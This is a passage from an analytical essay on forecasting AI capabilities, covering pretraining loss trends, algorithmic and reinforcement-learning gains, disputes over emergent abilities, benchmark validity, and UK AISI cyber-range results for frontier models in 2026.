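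The public capability indexes have no bend of comparable size. On 5 December METR offered a tentative explanation, which the Swedish news site Techkoll describes in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR suggests that loss and capability can follow different paths because models differ in how much use they make of additional output tokens. It presents this as a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less closely than its usual reports. The comparison involves Epoch's index and METR's own, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

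Forecasts depend heavily on what caused the bend. Going from 0.76 to 0.70, where Pachocki's window for further transformative capabilities begins, would take a model under five months at the new rate and nearly three years at the old one. If spare computation produced the fall, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up that computation.

### The wall of 2024 and 2025

People have predicted before that the gains were about to end. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts that in late 2024, Bloomberg and The Information reported that all three leading developers were disappointed with recent large training runs. Orion, OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4, improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's next Gemini fell short of internal expectations. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus for that year, then removed the date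 from its website.

The research firm SemiAnalysis replied that Claude 3.5 Opus had trained well and scaled as expected. It said Anthropic used the model to generate training data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of releasing it. This made commercial sense because large models are expensive to run. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the earlier Claude 3.0 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A larger model could therefore have been a success without being released.

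GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm the bad news. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. The reaction to GPT-5 that August was also muted. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* describes the launch as so uneventful that it left every point drafted beforehand unchanged.

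In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, as "an inflection point" at which many harder coding problems suddenly became solvable. Pretraining also started improving again, and Mowshowitz dates the change at OpenAI to GPT-5.3.

The reports were partly right, since pretraining loss at OpenAI hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But those who inferred that capabilities would stall were wrong, because the best score on Epoch's index rose by 29 points in the same period. This is the strongest evidence for the reply about successive S-curves, since one source of gains flattened and another replaced it almost at once. It is essentially a single case, though, which is not enough to estimate a dependable rate.

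### Splitting the gains by cause

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their computation have typically been too high. Anthropic had made a similar correction earlier, when it told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2025).

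Epoch AI defines algorithmic progress, or software progress, as a reduction in the computation needed to reach a given capability. If a new method lets a developer match last year's model with a sixth of the computation, it has a compute efficiency gain of six. The developer can also use it to build a better model with the same computation as last year.

Earlier estimates divided the credit more evenly between computation and algorithms. They had computation growing tenfold every 1.2 years, or nearly sevenfold a year, and Ho and colleagues put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. If outsiders overestimated the computation, as Kaplan says, they probably underestimated the gains from algorithms, since a model that reached the same score with less computation must have used that computation more efficiently.

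Much of the improvement that accompanied scaling, then, came from better methods, so a curve fitted to computation alone overstates what computation contributed. A shortage of chips would therefore not stop progress as abruptly as the phrase "gains from scale" suggests. But forecasts also become less certain, because a scaling law gives an expected return on the next tenfold increase in computation, and no comparable law predicts when researchers will next improve their methods.

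The gains from more computation and from better algorithms can't be cleanly separated, because some algorithms help more at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses estimates for the Transformer, which replaced an older network design called the LSTM. The Transformer improved efficiency sixfold at around 10^15 operations and 28-fold at 10^17. Extrapolating to the computation available when researchers introduced it in 2017 gives a gain of about 91-fold. If computers had stayed small, the Transformer would have looked like a modest improvement. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes the same point about the Transformer, and adds that developers had already set most other training choices about right, apart from the balance of model size and data, which they corrected in 2022.

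Small experiments can hold the computation nearly fixed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete publicly to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps, a 33-fold speedup with no additional chips. But METR (2026) warns that the contest's 124-million-parameter model may have little in common with one a thousand times larger, and that the record includes only ideas that worked.

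Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the gains from better data from the gains from better model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a publicly known recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, better data had produced a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so the new recipes did not need the new data to work.

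Research on model design was not necessarily less important. Patel and Han think its main contribution was to make very large training runs possible, because networks that train well at a small scale tend to become unstable or run out of memory at a large one. They also suspect that careful data filtering helps small models most, because large models have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. The 12-fold figure may therefore not apply to the models the public uses.

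None of these experiments covers reinforcement learning. The clearest evidence of its contribution comes from models with almost the same loss. The Chinese technology site behind IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the following figures from Kaplan's post:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
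| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which adds many internal benchmarks, so they can't be compared directly with the public scores. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with no real change in loss. At ten points a year, the pace of Epoch's index between GPT-4 and GPT-5, that gain would be more than two years of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

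### Ord's calculation on reinforcement learning

Some of those points come from longer running time, which a model trained with reinforcement learning also learns to use. In October 2025 Ord tried to estimate how much the training and the longer running time each contribute per unit of computation, and concluded that reinforcement learning scales very poorly.

He began with the charts OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a mathematics competition, giving the model 100 times more computation at running time raised its score from about 20% to about 80%. Other companies' models and another benchmark showed a similar pattern. Using 100 times more computation for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. That gain was about half as large, so going from 20% to 80% would take two 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times more computation. A later chart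 supported this estimate, with a score that rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord then compared this with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining computation. Matching one of those steps only by running the model for longer takes about 1,000 times more computation, according to earlier estimates he cites. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as running the model for longer, so matching a step with it alone would take about a million times more computation.

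Developers had got good value from reinforcement learning anyway because they had spent so little on it at first. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total bill by about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had already reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one more cheap jump. After that, developers would have to rely on running models for longer, which costs money on every use. He concluded that AI progress from added computation would be slower than people had thought.

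Since the 2026 models, Ord's calculation seems to have held up better than his forecast. He assumed that pretraining had stalled, but it was improving again within months. Capability scores rose faster than before, although his argument suggested a slowdown. The exchange rate he calculated between reinforcement learning and running time may still be right for the methods of 2024 and 2025, since later results don't contradict it. But Kaplan's figures imply that Anthropic advanced the frontier with far less than a million-fold increase in total computation, so the gains must have come largely from using computation better.

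To test the worry about running costs separately, a reader commenting on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggests checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizon does. If it did, developers would be sustaining the trend by spending more and more to run the models. The post itself holds that this is probably not happening.

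### Money, power and data

The inputs can't grow at their recent pace forever. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has increased 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. It explains that this was possible because factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips, and because vast quantities of text already existed in digital form. An industry can use up such existing resources only once, and the author expects some of these advantages to run out.

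Money is a limit too. Developing a leading model already costs billions of dollars, and only five companies have spent that much. If computation kept growing tenfold every 1.2 years and chips didn't get cheaper, a billion-dollar bill would reach a trillion dollars in 3.6 years. Falling chip prices delay that point but don't remove it. Judging by Anthropic's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the final training run may be a small part of the cost, and much of the rest presumably goes on experiments. Kaplan calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a shortage of chips would also slow progress in algorithms, after some delay.

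Power supply and construction time limit how quickly computation can grow. Ord pointed out that xAI had trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, and that using a million times more computation would mean replacing each chip with five new data centres of the same size and running them on five years of the world's electricity. This rules out one route, but not progress in general. In the nearer term, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, expects companies to complete only a fraction of the build-out of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra systems in 2028 and most of it in 2029. Computation may therefore increase in steps every few years, and a forecaster could easily mistake the pause between steps for a lasting limit.

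Data is the hardest limit to judge. The supply of internet text is limited, and so are the gains from filtering it. Developers now add synthetic data, which is text generated by models. Patel and Han did not test whether it can replace fresh text. They see no particular reason to think it can't, but warn that the main driver of pretraining progress would stall if the benefits of synthetic data turned out to be small. The fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 is some evidence that a lack of data was not yet holding the company back.

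### AI as a cause of its own progress

AI's help with research is a newer cause of gains that could offset some of these limits. After an investigation inside Anthropic, METR concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the report, METR saw no clear bottleneck ahead. Researchers estimate that AI's help with research could account for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

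The blogger nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024. The industry's acceleration in 2024 was an acceleration at OpenAI, and Anthropic's models did not accelerate until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two. Anthropic's acceleration may therefore be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year or so later than at OpenAI. Nobody credited AI assistants with the 2024 speed-up, because they weren't yet good enough.

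The shape of Anthropic's curve is also uncertain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the data also fit quite well with a single jump at the first of Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times steeper than before. METR had argued against a different explanation, a jump with no change in slope.

Measuring how much of the gain is due to AI is hard even with good access, because an analyst has to estimate how much human researchers and additional computation contributed and see what remains. METR (2026) points out that the evidence also lags, because a gain becomes visible only once a finished model has it. But the rival explanations predict different things for 2027. If Anthropic's faster rate comes from a late start on reinforcement learning, it should hold roughly constant or fade as the method matures. If the main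 cause is AI doing AI research, each better model should speed up work on the next, and the rate should keep rising for as long as the company has enough chips to test the ideas.

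## Whether better test scores mean particular new skills

Premise 3 of the argument from scaling is that if loss keeps falling and the capability indexes keep rising, dangerous capabilities will follow. It assumes that a better overall score is evidence about a particular skill, possibly one that nobody has tested.

Developers can often predict a model's loss before they train it, but not what the model will be able to do. One reason is that loss is an average over all the tokens in a large body of text. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on knowing how to find software flaws, and loss on those tokens falls from 2 to 1 in a new model. The typical probability the model gives the right token rises from about 14% to 37%, a large gain in that skill, but this lowers the overall loss by only 0.00001. An average over thousands of skills can also fall smoothly even if each skill arrives abruptly.

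### Why long tasks hide steady progress

Another reason is that most useful tasks take many steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. If a task needs ten steps in a row and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, the model completes about 11% of its attempts. At 95% per step it completes about 60%. For n independent steps with a chance p of getting each one right,

success = pⁿ

If each step is a single token, p is e^(−loss), so the probability of completing all n steps is e^(−n × loss). A modest fall in loss therefore has a much larger effect on long tasks than on short ones.

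| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

As a model's accuracy per step climbs steadily, the share of 50-step tasks it finishes stays near zero until that accuracy passes 90%, then rises steeply. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply.

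Real steps aren't independent. A model that checks its work can recover from some mistakes and do better than the table suggests. But if it can't do one of the required steps at all, it will fail the whole task, however good it is at the rest. Small errors in forecasting accuracy per step also lead to larger errors in forecasting success on long tasks. If one forecaster expects 93% accuracy per step and another expects 97%, the first would expect success on a 50-step task 3% of the time and the second 22%.

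### The dispute over sudden jumps

In 2022, 450 researchers published BIG-bench, a set of 204 tasks for language models. Larger models did steadily better on most tasks, but on others, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then jumped. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models' results.

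On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until the one with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10^22 operations to train. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters and about 10^23 operations. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the design of the network might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a larger model of the same basic design, then beat chance, so failure at one size was poor evidence that the approach could never work.

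The best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), argued that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-bench appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. One gave credit only if the whole answer matched exactly, and the other only if the model gave the correct option the highest probability.

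"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Scoring the same outputs by how much of each answer was wrong, instead of whether the whole answer was right, showed gradual improvement. With more test questions, even the small models got some answers exactly right, so some abilities had looked absent only because the test was too small to detect them. For example, a model with a 50% chance of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right gets about 3% of answers right, so it will score zero on a 20-question test more than half the time.

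Wei and colleagues had already warned in their 2022 paper that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains, and they found that loss on six of the tasks improved while accuracy was still near chance. But this didn't help them predict the model size at which accuracy would rise sharply. Wei later argued in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is no use to them. A smooth substitute measure is valuable if it lets us predict the all-or-nothing result from smaller models, and Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it could. On one task, transliterating the phonetic alphabet, even the loss had a sharp kink.

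This matters for dangerous capabilities because many harms are all-or-nothing, as when an attacker either gets into a network or doesn't. A smooth measure gives no warning if researchers find it only after the jump, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the worry that choosing such measures may be hindsight bias. The computer scientist Tianshi Li similarly objects in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) that Schaeffer and colleagues did not explain how to predict which measures will improve abruptly, or when. Windows on Theory points out that we may not even know how to divide a complex task into predictable parts until a model has solved it.

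The 2023 reply probably explains many of the recorded jumps, and it has a practical use. An evaluator who counts the completed steps of a simulated attack, and runs each attempt many times, will get an earlier warning than one who records only whether the attack worked, but the evaluator can count the steps only if they already know what the steps are.

### Luck in a single training run

Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that ability itself grows smoothly with scale. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that it sometimes doesn't, even under continuous measures. They took small Qwen2.5 models, reset the last layers to random values, and trained them further on mixtures of news text and questions from the MMLU exam. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture, changing only the random starting point.

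When exam questions made up 10% of the training mixture, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it never learned the multiple-choice format, while the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the same mixture, all scored about 25% or higher. The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy.

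On this account, the probability that a model learns a skill can rise gradually with scale, even though each model either has the skill or lacks it. Developers of the largest models can't afford to train 80 copies, so near the threshold, whether their one run produces the skill is partly luck. Forecasters should therefore estimate the probability that the next model will have the skill rather than predict the size at which it will appear. The experiments used tiny models and reset only part of each one, so we don't know how much luck affects the largest training runs.

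### Predicting a skill from loss or computation

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study. On only 18 of them (39%) did scores improve smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or at some point got worse with scale. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On one question-answering task, measuring loss on programming code instead of web pages reversed which of two training sets looked better.

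A more recent paper, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), seems to contradict this. It found that models of different sizes, trained in different ways, all fell on one curve relating loss to performance. But that curve shows average accuracy over five tasks, and an average can be smooth when its parts are not. For harder tasks such as programming, the models were too weak to score above chance, so the researchers measured how much probability the models gave to the correct answer. As the dispute over emergence showed, we can't tell from a smooth curve of that kind when a model will start to produce working programs.

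The training data matter too. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) found that models with the same loss can perform differently on particular tasks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if their pretraining data are the same. This lets a developer compare two designs cheaply. It is less useful to a forecaster, who can't use it to predict what a model will be able to do at a loss that no model has reached. The finding also covers only pretraining. OpenAI's o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o and was far more capable after reinforcement learning.

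Lourie, Cho and colleagues also showed that small experiments can easily mislead. They trained models with as few as four million parameters and tried different training settings, such as how far each update moves the parameters. They could not see a reliable scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but got an accurate one with 256. They warn that extending even the accurate curve to larger models compounds small errors.

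Another approach is to predict skills from computation. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered about 7,000 model versions and estimated, for six benchmarks, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining computation. They then checked whether a curve fitted to models from one period also fit models from the next. On four benchmarks, it did so to within two percentage points. On competition mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the earlier curve.

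This supports forecasts of general knowledge more than forecasts of the skills that developers have lately been training hardest. The researchers also compared old and new models only at levels of computation that both periods covered, so they showed that the relation between computation and scores can last for some months, but not that it holds for models larger than any yet built.

### Predicting a skill from other scores

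Forecasts are more accurate when they start from a model's results on other tests. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the possible scores available. Two numbers per model accounted for over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. When the researchers hid a score and predicted it from the others, the median error was 4.6 points. The median error was 4.8 points when they predicted scores for 27 newly released models, using five known scores for each and data from older models only.

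Half of the predictions were further off than that, and every benchmark in the table already had scores from at least eight models. The method predicts a new model's score on a test that other models have taken, so it has no data for a skill that nobody has measured. The researchers add that a predictable score doesn't make a test unnecessary, because running the test can still show where a model fails.

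Predicting the results of the strongest models from those of weaker ones is harder. Kearns describes a 2024 study in which Ruan and colleagues reduced each model's seven benchmark scores to three numbers and, using only weaker models, predicted the results of stronger ones on some of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. This partly answers Wei's challenge. Kearns ran a similar test on 19 reasoning tasks, fitting each method to the weakest 80% of models and predicting the top 20%. On average, a method that used the other tasks had a squared error of about 1.2, against 3.6 for a prediction from model size alone. But on two of the tasks, the better method failed badly, with errors of about 5 and 6, and there was no sign beforehand of which tasks these would be.

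### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Even a perfectly predicted score may not measure the skill we care about. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers infer traits such as openness from questionnaires because they can't observe them directly. Kearns applies two standard checks to AI benchmarks. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate, and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of different abilities. If a model's score on one mathematics test predicts its history score as well as it predicts its score on another mathematics test, we have evidence of a general ability to do well on tests but not of a separate mathematical ability.

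AI benchmarks do well on the first check and less well on the second. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.) Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 across the 19 reasoning tasks, with a range of 0.11 to 0.93. The average fell to 0.48 after removing the effect of model size, so some of the agreement among tests arises because larger models do better on almost everything.

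Kearns mainly proposes a statistical model that includes size explicitly to separate it from the underlying abilities. In an ordinary analysis, one dominant factor explained 72% of the shared variation. In the new model, the largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. But a version that rescaled the scores in the same way and left out size gave nearly the same three factors, so the difference seems to come mostly from the rescaling. The number of separate abilities that appear depends heavily on such choices.

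*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no index has a true unit of capability, so a five-point rise may be a small or a large change in what a model can do. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), two measures of what is supposedly the same capability behave very differently as computation grows. A developer who spends far more than its rivals ends up with almost no lead if the measure has a maximum, but the lead can persist if it has none. Which measure is right depends on how much the extra ability is worth in use, which may be quite different for a tutor and a hacker.

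### Uneven abilities and training for the test

A model can be excellent at one thing and poor at another that people find easier. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single component accounts for most of the differences between models. A smaller, borderline significant component, named after Anthropic's Claude models, is high for models that are good at acting as agents and weak at vision and mathematics. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* adds people to the index and extends it to four skills, because some tasks are trivial for people and hard for models, and one difficulty scale can't fit both. METR's much shorter time horizons for coffee-making and computer use by sight are examples of the same unevenness.

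Developers can also raise a score by training for the test. The simplest way is contamination, in which test questions get into the training data and the model memorises the answers. Kearns cites studies in which changing the names in an arithmetic problem, or paraphrasing a question, changed scores drastically. But contamination does not explain every high score. Zhang and colleagues looked for it in leading models' results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and found no clear evidence of it.

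Deliberate practice of tested skills is more common and harder to separate from real progress. Wei describes benchmarks as "essentially an 'optimization function' for researchers", because researchers work on whatever raises test scores. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a systematic procedure for this. Developers use test results to find a narrow weakness, add training data that should address it, and check whether the weakness is gone. This produces real skills, but mostly the ones covered by tests.

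Zhao and colleagues raised the share of exam questions in the training mixture from 5% to over 20%, and their small models went from mostly scoring near zero to all scoring around or above the level of guessing. Tripling the size of the model had much the same effect, so a higher score can come from either practice or scale. If scale raised the score, other skills probably improved too, but we can infer much less about them if developers added practice questions. Progress has been slower on WeirdML, a test that resembles recent training less closely than others do, which fits the worry that practice explains some of the gains elsewhere.

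### What a rising index says about an unmeasured skill

The Epoch Capabilities Index correlates with its component benchmarks at a median of 0.90, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96. This is partly because Epoch calculates the index from those same benchmarks. For a skill outside the index, the 0.68 correlation between tests in different categories is probably a better guide. If we treat it as the correlation between two normally distributed scores, a model one standard deviation above average on the index has about an 82% chance of being above average on the other skill. With a correlation of 0.46, the chance is about 70%.

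Comparing models released years apart inflates these correlations. Epoch's data for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, time horizons and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath correlate highly with other tests even though current models differ on them. The long span is arguably the right comparison for a forecast over several years, and it gives good reason to expect most measurable skills to improve, but it is a poor guide to whether the next model will have a particular skill.

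A correlation also describes only how the models rank, so their ranking on a task could match the index perfectly while every model remains close to useless at it. This could happen if the best model completes 2% of attempts and the worst 0.01%. To forecast when a skill becomes dangerous, we need at least a few earlier results on that skill and some idea of how many steps it takes. A rising index can then support a fairly confident forecast for the next model or two. Otherwise, we can say little more than that the skill will probably improve from an unknown starting point.

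Higher test scores should be stronger evidence of a new skill when that skill shares its steps with work developers already train models to do. Finding and exploiting software flaws relies on reading code, writing programs and using a terminal, all of which reinforcement learning can reward because a computer can check the result. Coaching a novice through a laboratory procedure depends partly on skills no program can score, such as noticing from a vague description that a cell culture has gone wrong. A ten-point rise in the index is therefore better evidence of improvement at hacking than at coaching laboratory work.

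## What happened to hacking, biology and research skills as models improved

Test results since 2023 show whether hacking and laboratory skills rose along with general scores. Evaluators have measured hacking most often and most directly. The evidence on biology is more limited, and most of the evidence on AI research comes from the companies doing that research.

### Hacking tests from 2023 to 2026

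The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has tracked their hacking skills since 2023. In its shorter tests, called capture-the-flag challenges, a model must exploit a weakness in a prepared system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Success on apprentice-level challenges rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could complete expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

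Real attacks link dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Opus 4.6 never finished, so a score that counted only completed attacks would have missed that it got halfway on average.

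In May, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. Ten attempts per model are too few to show that the newer Mythos Preview was really better on The Last Ones, but it also completed Cooling Tower, a range that no earlier model had finished.

| Reported | Range | Model | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
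| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range. It has stronger security controls and no planted route through it, so a model has to find its own. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6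 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Those costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), which also lists the conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. AISI ran the models with their safeguards off. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had turned off one Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent security updates. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

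A setup error mattered more because it gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though no login credentials, so they never had to break in from outside. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this position as "assumed compromise". AISI plans to test starting from both inside and outside in the next version.

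Other conditions made the tasks harder for the models, which had no internet access or human guidance. AISI regards the results as a minimum and says that better tools or a larger budget could have improved them. The perfect score also calls for some caution, since a model with a 78% success rate would still succeed in all twelve attempts about 5% of the time.

An earlier section gave an invented example of a hacking test on a well-defended network. A pass was 12 times more likely if present methods lead to dangerous capability (hypothesis A) than if they don't (hypothesis B), and the chance of a pass under B was only 5%. Zero Energy had no active defenders and an open inner door, so a pass under B was more likely than in that example. If we put that chance at 20% and change nothing else, the ratio falls to 3, and the result raises a forecaster's probability for A from 20% to 43% instead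 of 75%. That is still a much larger shift than a release that only matches the trend would cause.

A second evaluator, the security company Irregular, found a large but less dramatic improvement on its FrontierCyber test, which asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and on easy ones from 14% to 63%. Neither model solved a challenge in the top "elite" category. On Zero Energy, Sol scored zero and Astra scored 100%. We would expect this pattern if accuracy on each step rose moderately, since taking over a whole network requires many steps.

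### Was hacking ahead of the general trend?

Until early 2026, models' hacking skills improved about as fast as their other computer skills. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates time horizons as METR does, but for hacking tasks and at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks over the same period.

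Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above AISI's trend. AISI can't tell from its tasks whether this is an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit on how much text it could process per task. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. Experts had also timed only about a third of the tasks, and the other lengths are estimates.

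Adding Mythos Preview to METR's software series shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4 months. One model can't change the trend in a long series much, so this is only weak evidence that the model was further ahead at hacking than at programming.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested the same question with more data. It separates finding a flaw in software from exploiting it, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about exploiting flaws, into a hacking version of its capabilities index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

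Some commentators had concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good. Epoch attributes that conclusion partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which performed close to GPT-5.5, and partly to benchmarks on which both models already scored near the maximum. Newer and harder benchmarks showed a clear gap.

The recent rise in recorded software flaws may reflect heavier searching more than better models. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws publicly recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had just given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, with up to $100 million in credits, to secure their software. They were searching far harder than before, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. A startup called AISLE reported that even some small open models recognised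 several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

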